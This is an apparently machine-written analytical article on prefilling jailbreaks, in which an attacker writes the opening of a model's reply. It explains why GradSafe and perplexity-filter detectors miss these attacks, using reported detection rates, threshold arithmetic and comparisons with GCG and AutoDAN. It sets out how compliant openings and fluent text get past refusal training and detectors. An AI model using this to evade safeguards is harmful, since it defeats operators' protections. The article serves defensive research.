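# Why gradient-based and perplexity-based jailbreak detectors miss prefilling attacks

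## What a prefilling attack is and where a detector can look for it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of such a model anyway. An operator who runs a model for other people can add a jailbreak detector, a program that scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold.

A prefilling attack is a jailbreak in which the attacker states the harmful request in plain words but also writes the start of the model's reply, called the prefill. The prefill might be "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. Two well-known detector designs miss most of these attacks. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. GradSafe flags prompts whose gradients (roughly, the changes that a training step on the prompt would make to the model's weights) resemble those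 of known unsafe prompts. In a comparison that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, GradSafe flagged nearly all harmful requests with no attack added, but at most 12% of prefilling attacks.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

A chat model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, as its input. Software joins the separate messages a user sees into this sequence using a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that indicate where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. For a single question, the sequence contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model starts generating after that last marker.

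At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the turn. The fifth token of a reply therefore depends on the question, the template's markers and the first four tokens of the reply. The sequence doesn't record who wrote those four tokens, so any text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn counts as the reply so far when the model computes the next token.

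This makes the definition of a prefill short. Write $x$ for everything up to the point where the reply begins, and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the reply. In ordinary use the model's own distribution supplies every one of them:

$$y_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

With a prefill of length $k$, somebody else fixes the first $k$ reply tokens as $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$, and free generation starts at token $k+1$:

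$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k).$$

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) defines the attack the same way, except that it counts positions from the start of the whole sequence. The attacker chooses the first $k$ tokens of the response without changing the request or the model's weights.

Prefilling also has ordinary uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave programmers the example of starting the model's reply with a curly bracket. An object in JSON, a common data format, begins with that bracket, so the model skips any introduction and outputs an object that another program can read. Anthropic also recommended prefilling for keeping a character consistent in role play. A prefilling attack uses the same mechanism, but starts the reply with an agreement to help instead of a bracket.

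### Why a compliant opening weakens refusal

The usual explanation for why prefilling attacks work is that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the model's next-token probabilities at the very beginning of a reply. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this explanation from earlier work by Qi and colleagues. The training data pair harmful questions with refusals, so the model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. The data contain few replies that start to comply and then refuse, so once a compliant opening is in place, the most probable continuation is more compliance.

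Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of opening its reply to a harmful request compliantly, and a 0.9 probability of continuing harmfully after that opening. The direct request then produces a harmful answer through that opening less than once in a thousand tries. A prefill supplies the opening, so the rate rises to nine in ten. To lower the second probability, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on replies that begin by agreeing and then change course with a "However".

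Safety training is much shallower in some models than in others. Xue and colleagues prefilled six tokens and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering, on AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the rate was 92.7% for Falcon 7B and 20.0% for Llama 2 13B. They also compared Vicuna 13B with a version that lacks safety alignment and found that alignment gave no protection against prefills, but that is a single pair of models, and the Llama 2 result suggests that some training does help. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 73.1% with the phrase-matching rule and 22.9% with a language model trained as a judge.

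*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested prefills of different lengths. Coalson and Hong drew 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and from HarmBench, a similar collection that also supplies the opening of a compliant answer to each request. They prefilled the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of that opening on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over models and lengths, the attack succeeded 49.6% of the time. The paper mainly studies a training method that repeatedly finds a direction in the model's internal activations that carries refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. After this training, the average success rate fell to 21.7%.

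Llama3-8B accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in that average, because prefilling attacks still succeeded against it 83.5% to 87.5% of the time after training. On three of the other four models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B), success after training stayed at or below 5.5% and hardly changed as the prefill grew from 5 to 25 tokens. The trained Llama3-8B did resist six attacks that work through the user's message, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. Resistance to jailbreaks in the prompt evidently does not always carry over to prefills, and Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training aimed at prefills specifically.

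Much longer prefills are stronger still. Yang and colleagues tested undefended models with no prefill, with a short fixed one, and with 500 tokens of forced reply. These are their success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests:

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
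| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

Their judge assessed only the newly generated text, so the attacker's own words do not inflate the figures. Most of the rise comes with the short prefill, although the model's internal refusal signals keep weakening as the prefill gets longer. The short prefill is also more worrying in practice, because an attacker who can already write 500 tokens of a harmful answer has less need of the model.

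### Who can write the opening

Anyone who runs a model with open weights can prefill it, because they control the whole token sequence. Xue and colleagues therefore describe prefilling as mainly a threat to open models. A closed model can be prefilled only if the provider's interface lets customers submit an unfinished assistant message.

Anthropic used to allow prefilling but has been withdrawing it. In its guide to prefilling, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the sample model, the programmer ended the list of messages with a partial assistant message, which the model then continued. Prefilling did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model generates reasoning before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Code that prefills Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor,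 Haiku 5.5, released on October 7. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, returns an error when a request contains a prefill, as Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises programmers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Anthropic also scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026.

A detector for prefilling attacks is mainly useful to an operator who hosts a model for others and accepts partial assistant messages, or raw text with the chat template already filled in. A provider that rejects prefills has no need to detect them, and a person who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the detector off.

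### What a detector can read

Such an operator can give the detector the user's turn alone, the user's turn with the prefill, or the text the model generates.

In a prefilling attack, the user's turn is the direct request, word for word. A detector that reads only the user's turn must therefore give the request the same score with or without a prefill. If adding prefills to the same set of requests makes a detector's results worse, its calculation must include the prefill. However, a detector that reads only the user's turn can miss harmful content in the prefill when the user's message looks innocent.

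A detector that receives both the user's turn and the prefill has the entire attack as input, but it has to turn two different pieces of text into one score. A score that averages over tokens gives each token of the prefill as much weight as each token of the request, so a long prefill can outweigh a short request. A score taken at the last token depends on a position that the attacker has chosen. The score also depends on whether the operator passes the prefill to the detector as part of the assistant's turn or adds it to the end of the user's message, because this changes where the template's markers fall.

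Detectors that use the model's internals can avoid some of these problems. A hidden state is the vector of a model's activations at one layer and one token position. In a model that generates from left to right, each hidden state depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it, so the hidden states over the user's message are the same with or without a prefill. Yang and colleagues use this property in their defence. They take a reading at the token that names the assistant's role, just before the reply begins, and use it as a reference while the model processes the prefill and continues the reply.

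A detector that checks the generated text can judge the harmful answer itself, whatever attack produced it. However, it can't run until the model has generated something, and if the operator streams the reply, the user may have read part of it before the detector flags it. If the detector receives the continuation without the prefill, the text may also start mid-sentence.

Most research on jailbreak detection has dealt with attacks that leave traces in the user's turn, such as GCG and AutoDAN. GCG appends a suffix, usually gibberish by the end, to the harmful request and uses gradients to swap the suffix's tokens one after another until an affirmative reply becomes likely. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreak templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm into fluent text that wraps the request. GCG uses a lot of computation to make the model open its reply with an agreement, which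 a prefilling attacker can write directly. Coalson and Hong took their prefills from the replies that GCG uses as its targets. A prefilling attack therefore needs no odd suffix or elaborate story, and the text it adds can be short and fluent.

### How to score a detector

Three measures recur in the experiments on these detectors. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that a detector flags at a fixed threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags at the same threshold. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores inputs at random and 1 for a detector that ranks every harmful input above every harmless one.

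A detector might give four harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless requests scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests and one of the five harmless ones, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. The AUROC is the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmful request has the higher score. This is true of 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

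Now suppose that prefills lower the four harmful scores to 0.48, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.3, while the harmless scores stay the same. The detection rate drops to zero because no harmful score reaches the threshold. But the harmful score is still higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An operator could recover some of the lost detections by lowering the threshold to 0.42, which would flag three of the four attacks and keep the false positive rate at 20%. If the AUROC had fallen to 0.5 or below, lowering the threshold would on the whole have flagged harmless inputs at least as fast as attacks.

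## The measured failure on three models

The detection rates for GradSafe and the perplexity filter on prefilling attacks come from a single experiment. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed SALO, a new jailbreak detector that looks for signs of refusal in a model's hidden states. They compared it with four existing detectors, including these two, on direct requests and three attacks (prefilling, GCG and AutoDAN). The failures on prefilling attacks are therefore baseline results, which Hu and colleagues discuss in only a few sentences.

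### How the comparison worked

The experiment used three open-weight chat models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The direct requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 requests. For the prefilling attack, Hu and colleagues forced the reply to begin with an affirmative prefix, but they do not give its wording or length. They used only 250 AdvBench requests for AutoDAN to save computation, which suggests that the other tests used all 520.

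Each detector needed a threshold score above which it would flag an input. Hu and colleagues set the thresholds using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that researchers use to check whether a safety system overreacts. Many of the safe prompts look harmful at first glance, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). For each detector on each model, they chose the score that 10% of the safe prompts (25 of 250) exceeded. They then kept this threshold fixed and counted how many direct requests and how many attacks scored above it.

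They describe this as a conservative test. Ordinary users ask fewer questions that look harmful, so a detector with this threshold should raise false alarms on far fewer than 10% of their questions. This reasoning makes sense for GradSafe, which is meant to react to harmful requests and may mistake a harmless question for one. It is less clear that it applies to a perplexity filter, which reacts to improbable wording. Such a filter is no more likely to wrongly flag a question about killing a Python process than any other short question.

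Hu and colleagues also computed each detector's AUROC for separating unsafe from safe prompts in XSTest. XSTest contains no prefills, so this figure measures how well a detector distinguishes plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones.

### The detection rates

These are the results for the two detectors, together with the share of prefilled requests that each model refused by itself, with no detector in place:

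| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, direct requests flagged | 99.4% | 88.1% | 100% |
| GradSafe, prefilled requests flagged | 0% | 1.7% | 12.0% |
| Perplexity filter, direct requests flagged | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter, prefilled requests flagged | 39.2% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Model's own refusals, prefilled requests | 24.8% | 15.0% | 39.8% |
| GradSafe, AUROC on XSTest | 0.942 | 0.950 | 0.984 |
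| Perplexity filter, AUROC on XSTest | 0.595 | 0.570 | 0.481 |

On every model, GradSafe flagged a smaller share of the prefilled requests than the model refused on its own. On Qwen it added nothing, so 75.2% of the attacks got past both the model and the detector. On the other two models, how much it added depends on how many of the flagged attacks the model would have refused anyway. GradSafe and Llama's own refusals together stopped between 39.8% and 51.8% of the attacks. The lower figure applies if Llama refused every attack that GradSafe flagged, and the higher if it refused none of them.

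This range is much wider for the perplexity filter. The filter and the model together stopped between 39.2% and 64.0% of the attacks on Qwen, and between 43.7% and 83.5% on Llama. On Mistral, the filter added nothing to the 15.0% that the model refused. An operator would need to know how many attacks both stopped to judge how much the filter adds, and that can't be calculated from the separate rates. The refusal figures are also approximate because such counts depend heavily on the judge, as Xue and colleagues found with the same Llama model.

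### Only GradSafe lost an ability

Bad configuration is unlikely to explain GradSafe's failure on prefilled requests, because the detector worked on plain ones. I checked for this because the paper reporting the failure promotes a rival method. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the detector with an older model, Llama 2 7B, and tested it on XSTest. It flagged 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts (95.0%), and 85.6% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. This implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate of roughly 13%. Hu and colleagues ran GradSafe on three newer models at a similar false positive rate, and it again caught most direct requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.94 on XSTest.

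On Qwen, 99.4% of the direct requests scored above the threshold and none of the prefilled ones did. If both tests used the same requests, the prefill moved at least 99.4% of them from above the threshold to below it. The minimum is 86.4% for Mistral and 88.0% for Llama, so GradSafe's failure is not confined to a few borderline requests.

The perplexity filter could hardly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they were stated plainly. It flagged between 0% and 1.5% of the direct requests, and its AUROC on XSTest was close to 0.5 on all three models. This is unsurprising, because the filter measures how improbable a text is, and a harmful request can be written in fluent English. The filter did flag every GCG attack, which is the kind of attack it is suited to detect.

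Hu and colleagues nevertheless say in their introduction that detection by both gradient-based and perplexity-based methods collapses to nearly zero on attacks such as prefilling. For the perplexity filter, this matches only the result on Mistral, where the detection rate fell from 1.5% to 0%. On Qwen and Llama, the rate rose from 0% to about 40%. The abstract of *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* on the ICML site makes the narrower claim that SALO improves detection on several kinds of attack at one fixed operating point.

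The rise to about 40% probably shows that the filter is reacting to the added text rather than recognising harm. It flagged none of the same requests without the prefill on those two models, so the prefill, or the way the software joined it to the request, must have raised the scores. A harmless request with the same prefill might well be flagged too. An operator doesn't need a statistical filter to detect a prefill, because the software that receives the request can see the partial assistant message.

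### Why 0% is worse than chance

Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of the safe XSTest prompts exceed it. A detector that ignored its input and produced random scores would therefore flag about 10% of any set of prompts, or about 52 of the 520 prefilled requests. GradSafe flagged none on Qwen and about 9 on Mistral, both far too few to be explained by chance. On Llama it flagged about 62, which is within the normal variation of a random detector.

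The prefill must systematically lower GradSafe's scores rather than just make them noisier. On Qwen, nearly all direct requests scored above the threshold, but GradSafe flagged none of the prefilled ones. If the prefill were equally likely to raise or lower each score, a request that started above the threshold would stay above it at least half the time, and GradSafe would still have flagged about half of the prefilled requests.

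How far down is another matter. A detection rate of 0% means that every attack scored below the threshold, and therefore below the highest-scoring tenth of the safe prompts. It does not mean that the attacks scored below the typical safe prompt. If $t$ is the detection rate at a 10% false positive rate, the AUROC can lie anywhere in this range:

$$0.9\,t \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 0.9 + 0.1\,t$$

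The lower limit holds because each flagged attack ranks above at least the 90% of safe prompts that fall below the threshold. The upper limit is reached when the flagged attacks rank above every safe prompt and the remaining attacks rank just under the threshold, still above that same 90%.

For direct requests on Qwen, $t$ is 0.994, so the AUROC against the safe XSTest prompts must be between about 0.89 and 1. For prefilled requests, $t$ is 0, and the AUROC could be anything from 0 to 0.9. If it were 0.9, a slightly lower threshold would catch most of the attacks with few extra false alarms, whereas an AUROC of 0 would mean that the detector ranks every attack as safer than every safe prompt. Hu and colleagues report no AUROC for the prefilled requests, so GradSafe is below chance at this threshold but its ranking as a whole may not be.

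In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), a perplexity detector had an AUROC of 0.0084 on one family of jailbreaks against Guanaco-13B, which tell the model in the user's message not to use the usual refusal phrases. The detector gave the attack the higher score in fewer than 1 in 100 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt. A rule that flagged the *least* perplexing prompts would have had an AUROC above 0.99 on this family, but it would have missed the gibberish suffixes that perplexity filters are meant to catch. Similarly, even if GradSafe's scores on prefilled requests turned out to be consistently low, reversing its rule for all inputs would make it miss direct requests, which it gives high scores.

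### What text the detectors must have received

A prefill cannot change the score of a detector that reads only the user's turn, yet GradSafe's detection rate on Qwen fell from 99.4% to 0%. Either GradSafe scored text that included the prefill, or the two tests differed in some other way, such as the requests or the template around them.

The prefill is the likelier explanation. When Hu and colleagues added it, the rates of the other detectors in the comparison also changed, as one would expect if every detector received the whole attack. For example, the rate for a linear probe on Mistral dropped from 98.7% to 68.1%. However, Hu and colleagues do not specify what text each detector scored, so this remains an inference. One could check it in the scoring code (their repository is Exbilar/SALO).

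The perplexity filter's AUROC ranged from 0.481 to 0.595 across the three columns, even though the XSTest prompts were the same in each. If a single language model had scored the bare prompts, all three values would have been identical. The filter must therefore have used a different scoring model for each column or put the prompts in a different template. Most likely each chat model computed the perplexity of its own input.

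The question matters more for GradSafe, because the original method has no place for a prefill. GradSafe inserts the user's prompt into a fixed sentence that asks a helpful assistant for help with a query, and pairs the result with the compliance token "Sure" as a hypothetical reply. Someone running this method on a prefilled request has to adapt it. They could add the prefill to the end of the user's prompt, which treats it as something the user wrote. They could put it at the start of the reply, followed by "Sure". Or they could drop "Sure" and compute the gradient on the prefill itself. There is no reason to expect these three calculations to give the same score.

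An operator could also leave out the prefill and run GradSafe only on the user's query, which is how *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), an evaluation of commercial and open safety filters, treats it. With the same thresholds, GradSafe would then flag prefilled AdvBench requests at the same rates as direct ones (99.4%, 88.1% and 100%). *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling on open models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, recommends placing safety classifiers in general on the prompt side, because there they are immune to attacks placed in the reply.

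The finding that GradSafe fails therefore applies only when the prefill is included in its calculation. An operator can leave the prefill out when the user's message states the harmful request openly, as every AdvBench request does. The comparison contains no attacks that pair an innocent message with a harmful prefill, so it does not show how much detection an operator would lose by ignoring the prefill.

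### The missing test on harmless prefills

Hu and colleagues set every threshold using prompts without a prefill, then applied it to requests with one. They did not run the detectors on harmless requests with the same affirmative prefill, so two different kinds of GradSafe failure would look the same in their results.

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5 and scores direct harmful requests at about 0.8 and harmless ones at about 0.4. A prefill lowers the harmful scores to 0.45, and the detection rate drops to zero. If the prefill lowers the harmless scores by the same amount, to 0.05, the detector still separates the two groups. The operator only needs a second threshold of, say, 0.25 for requests that contain a prefill, and the software can apply it automatically by checking whether a prefill is present. But if harmless requests with a prefill also score 0.45, no threshold can separate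 the two groups.

The same test would show what the perplexity filter detected on Qwen and Llama. If it also flagged about 40% of harmless requests with the affirmative opening, its detection rates of 39.2% and 43.7% would not be evidence that it detects harm. The paper's appendix shows that even a perfect detection rate on attacks can mean little. A simple baseline that averages hidden states over the whole input flagged every prefilled attack on two models, although its AUROC on XSTest was slightly below 0.5.

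A fair set of harmless prefills would also include ordinary uses such as JSON output and role play. Operators accept prefills to support these uses, so a detector that flagged them would make the feature useless.

### How far the results reach

The comparison covers one kind of affirmative prefix on three models, all released in 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong found that models of this size differ a great deal in how they respond to prefills, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for other models. The length of the prefix is also unknown. A detector might catch a three-word prefix and miss a thirty-word one, or the reverse, and a single rate for each model isn't enough to tell which.

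Another limit, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, is that results at one false positive rate do not replace a full sweep of thresholds on the traffic a real deployment would receive. XSTest probably makes GradSafe look worse on prefilled requests than ordinary traffic would. Its safe prompts resemble harmful ones, which tends to raise their GradSafe scores and therefore the threshold. An operator who set the threshold using everyday questions would probably get a lower one, which might catch some of the attacks missed here. However, GradSafe still caught direct requests at this threshold, so the threshold's strictness alone cannot account for the drop.

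There is little independent evidence on the same combination of detector and attack. The closest result in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* is for prefix injection, an attack in which the user's message asks the model to begin its reply with a given phrase. GradSafe's AUROC on one version of this attack was 0.58, not far from chance. This is consistent with the idea that a compliant opening interferes with GradSafe, but in prefix injection the added text is in the user's turn and the model writes the opening itself.

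Hu and colleagues suggest that GradSafe fails because attacks such as GCG and prefilling make "Sure" a natural next word, which suppresses the gradient that would otherwise show the model's resistance to complying. They did not test this. They report no probabilities for "Sure" with and without a prefill and no gradients for prefilled requests, and they did not try a neutral opening that makes agreement no more likely. A full explanation would also need to account for the results on Llama, where GradSafe flagged 76.4% of the GCG attacks but only 12.0% of the prefilled requests, although both attacks aim at the same affirmative opening.

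## How perplexity filters work and why a fluent prefill passes

A perplexity filter runs a language model over a finished text and records the probability that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

The term $-\ln P$ is a token's surprisal, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.9 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, their average surprisal is 2.07 nats and the perplexity is about 8, the same as if each token had been one of eight equally likely options.

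The perplexity formula does not take meaning into account. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with scores from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The typo raises the score almost eightfold without changing the meaning, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it.

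### Scoring the whole prompt or parts of it

For their comparison, Hu and colleagues cite the perplexity filter from *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). The protected model computes the perplexity of its own input. The paper tried two versions of the filter. One averages the per-token loss over the whole prompt, and the other splits the prompt into consecutive ten-token chunks and flags it if any chunk scores too high.

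Scoring a prompt in chunks helps because an average over a long prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a 200-token prompt has an average loss of 3.5 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 33, and an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each. The average rises to only 4 nats and the perplexity to 55. A chunk of pure gibberish has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is.

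Both versions caught nearly every GCG attack on five models of about 7 billion parameters. They also flagged harmless everyday requests from the AlpacaEval dataset, with the whole-prompt version flagging 6.3% on average and the chunked version 8.9%. On Guanaco, the chunked version flagged 16.2%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one in ten ordinary requests, and suggest that the filter could instead pass suspicious prompts on to other defences.

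Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, dealt with false alarms differently. They found that prompts with GCG suffixes had extremely high perplexity under GPT-2, but so did many harmless prompts. They therefore trained a classifier on both a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens, because the same perplexity can be normal in a short prompt and suspicious in a long one.

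The later paper *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels individual tokens as adversarial or not, using their probabilities and the surrounding context. This locates the gibberish as well as detecting it, but it still depends on the attack containing improbable tokens.

### Thresholds set to catch gibberish

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, and the chunk threshold at the highest perplexity of any chunk, so none of the plain requests can trigger the filter. *SafeAligner* (2024) uses a perplexity filter as a baseline, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. It sets the threshold the same way and credits this convention to earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The convention is reasonable for measuring how well a filter detects suffixes, because any detection must come from the suffix.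 But a filter with this threshold is designed to pass plainly worded harmful requests, like the one in a prefilling attack.

A widely available commercial filter sets its default threshold from attack prompts instead. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for the NeMo Guardrails library, describes a rule that computes the perplexity of a prompt's beginning and end with GPT-2 Large and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. That threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts that NVIDIA generated with GCG, so the rule catches 49 of them. It flags only 0.04% of NVIDIA's harmless prompts, but NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and non-English text. The rule also ignores texts of 20 words or fewer, so it skips many short requests even with a short prefill attached.

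Thresholds from different filters are hard to compare because each scoring model assigns its own probabilities, and a reported perplexity is incomplete without the name of that model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) computed perplexity with Llama 2 7B, counting the system prompt and the chat template as context. It used a threshold of 5,000 for windows and 15,900 for whole strings. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), papers that propose attacks usually compute perplexity with the target model, whereas papers that propose defences more often use one separate model for everything.

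The threshold that Hu and colleagues took from the safe XSTest prompts is much stricter than NVIDIA's, but almost every direct request still passed. Length may be part of the reason. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) points out that later tokens in a sentence are usually easier to predict than earlier ones, so longer sentences tend to have lower perplexity. XSTest contains many very short questions, which could push the threshold above the perplexity of a typical AdvBench request. Nobody has checked whether length had this effect in the comparison.

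### What a prefill does to the average

Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens that cost 3.5 nats each. An attacker could add a prefill of 8 tokens at 1.5 nats each, since the stock opening of a helpful reply is easy to predict. Or the attacker could add a GCG suffix of 20 tokens at 9 nats each. These numbers are invented, but they give the following scores:

| Scored text | Tokens | Average cost (nats) | Perplexity | Highest chunk of ten |
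|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 12 | 3.50 | 33 | 33 |
| Request and prefill | 20 | 2.70 | 15 | 33 |
| Request and gibberish suffix | 32 | 6.94 | 1,030 | 8,100 |

The prefill more than halves the perplexity of the whole text, so the attack looks more ordinary than the request alone. It leaves the highest chunk's perplexity unchanged because the first ten tokens of the request are still there. The suffix greatly increases both values. A rule like NVIDIA's would still miss the suffix if it used the whole-text value of 1,030, which is why it matters to score the end of the prompt separately.

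The average loss per token of the combined text always lies between the average for the request and the average for the prefill, scored in its position after the request. If both averages are below the threshold, the combined text passes the filter. For the 20-token text in the table to reach NVIDIA's threshold, the 8 prefill tokens would need an average loss of 13.6 nats, which is a probability of about 1 in 770,000 per token.

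An attacker who uses GCG has to sacrifice effectiveness to get this low a perplexity. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity to GCG's objective. With a small penalty, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the chunked one. With larger penalties, the optimised prompts became less effective than plain harmful requests. The optimiser couldn't find suffixes that were both fluent and effective, a trade-off that a prefilling attacker does not face.

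Another rule in NVIDIA's library divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags values above 89.79. It targets long, fluent jailbreaks, so it could catch a very long prefill. If the prefill in the example grew to 500 tokens with the same average loss per token, the perplexity of the whole text would fall to 4.7. The ratio would be 109 with length counted in tokens, and higher in characters. But a long, well-written email would get a similar score. In NVIDIA's own data, the rule caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts, and the prompt with the highest ratio was not a jailbreak.

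### Evidence from other fluent attacks

Tests of perplexity filters on fluent attacks mostly agree with this arithmetic. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences that work on a model's input, including a perplexity filter, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were attacks in ordinary prose, such as role-play scenarios, invented personas and hypothetical stories, and none used a prefill. The filter compared scores over a sliding window of ten tokens with five different thresholds.

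The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from running 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. Because no prompt crossed the lowest threshold, none could cross the other four, and those four add no information. If the score also did not depend on the model under attack, the result amounts to zero detections among 100 prompts, and the true detection rate for such prompts could still be as high as about 3%.

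Pratap and colleagues conclude that the usual boundary is inverted, with attacks scoring at or below harmless text. Their detection counts don't establish this. The counts show that no attack scored above the filter's threshold, but not how harmless prompts scored. Pratap and colleagues also don't name the scoring model. They say a further 803 records were filtered through a "token-ratio heuristic" even though no score crossed a threshold, and it is unclear what that step did. The audit is still good evidence that a filter built to catch gibberish misses fluent attacks written by people. Pratap and colleagues note that Alon and Kamfonas had already acknowledged this limit in their own method.

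*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity filtering on emails that contained hidden instructions for Google's Gemini. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that writes readable text. Even automatically optimised suffixes do not always raise perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the BEAST attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 examples, and the maximum perplexity of only 2. Perplexity also varied so much between examples that any single threshold would have produced many errors.

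None of these experiments used prefills. They support the general claim that fluent attacks pass perplexity filters, which makes the result on two of Hu and colleagues' models harder to explain.

### Why did the filter catch some prefills?

The filter caught about 40% of the prefilled requests on Qwen and Llama, and none on Mistral. Hu and colleagues explain only the Mistral result, which they attribute to the natural wording of attacks such as prefilling and AutoDAN. But while the filter also missed every AutoDAN attack on Mistral, it flagged 32.8% of them on Qwen and 67.2% on Llama, so natural wording can't fully explain the results on those two models.

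The request comes before the prefill, so adding the prefill does not change how predictable the request's tokens are. If the filter averaged over the whole text, a prefill could therefore push the text above the threshold only if the prefill's own tokens averaged above it. In that case, for about 40% of the requests on Qwen and Llama, the prefill's tokens were on average harder to predict than those in nine out of ten safe XSTest prompts, even though the prefill may have been fluent English.

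Refusal training could have made a compliant opening improbable if each chat model scored its own input, as seems likely. The pattern across models fits this idea. With no attack and no detector, Qwen refused 97.9% of the direct requests and Llama 96.9%, but Mistral refused only 65.0%. A compliant opening should therefore raise perplexity least on Mistral, where the filter caught nothing.

The size of the effect is hard to explain this way. In the example with 8 prefill tokens, suppose that only the first is unexpected and the other seven still have a surprisal of 1.5 nats each. The first token would need a surprisal of 17.5 nats, a probability of 1 in 40 million, to bring the average back to the request's 3.5 nats. With a prefill of three tokens, a probability of about 1 in 1,800 would be enough. The explanation is therefore more plausible if the prefix was very short.

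An unexpected "Sure" at the start of the reply can't explain the filter's results on AutoDAN, because AutoDAN attacks contain no forced reply. Those results still follow the same order across the three models: highest on Llama, lower on Qwen and zero on Mistral. Something about the scoring on Mistral may have kept all fluent attacks below the threshold. Perhaps the safe prompts used to set the threshold had unusually high scores.

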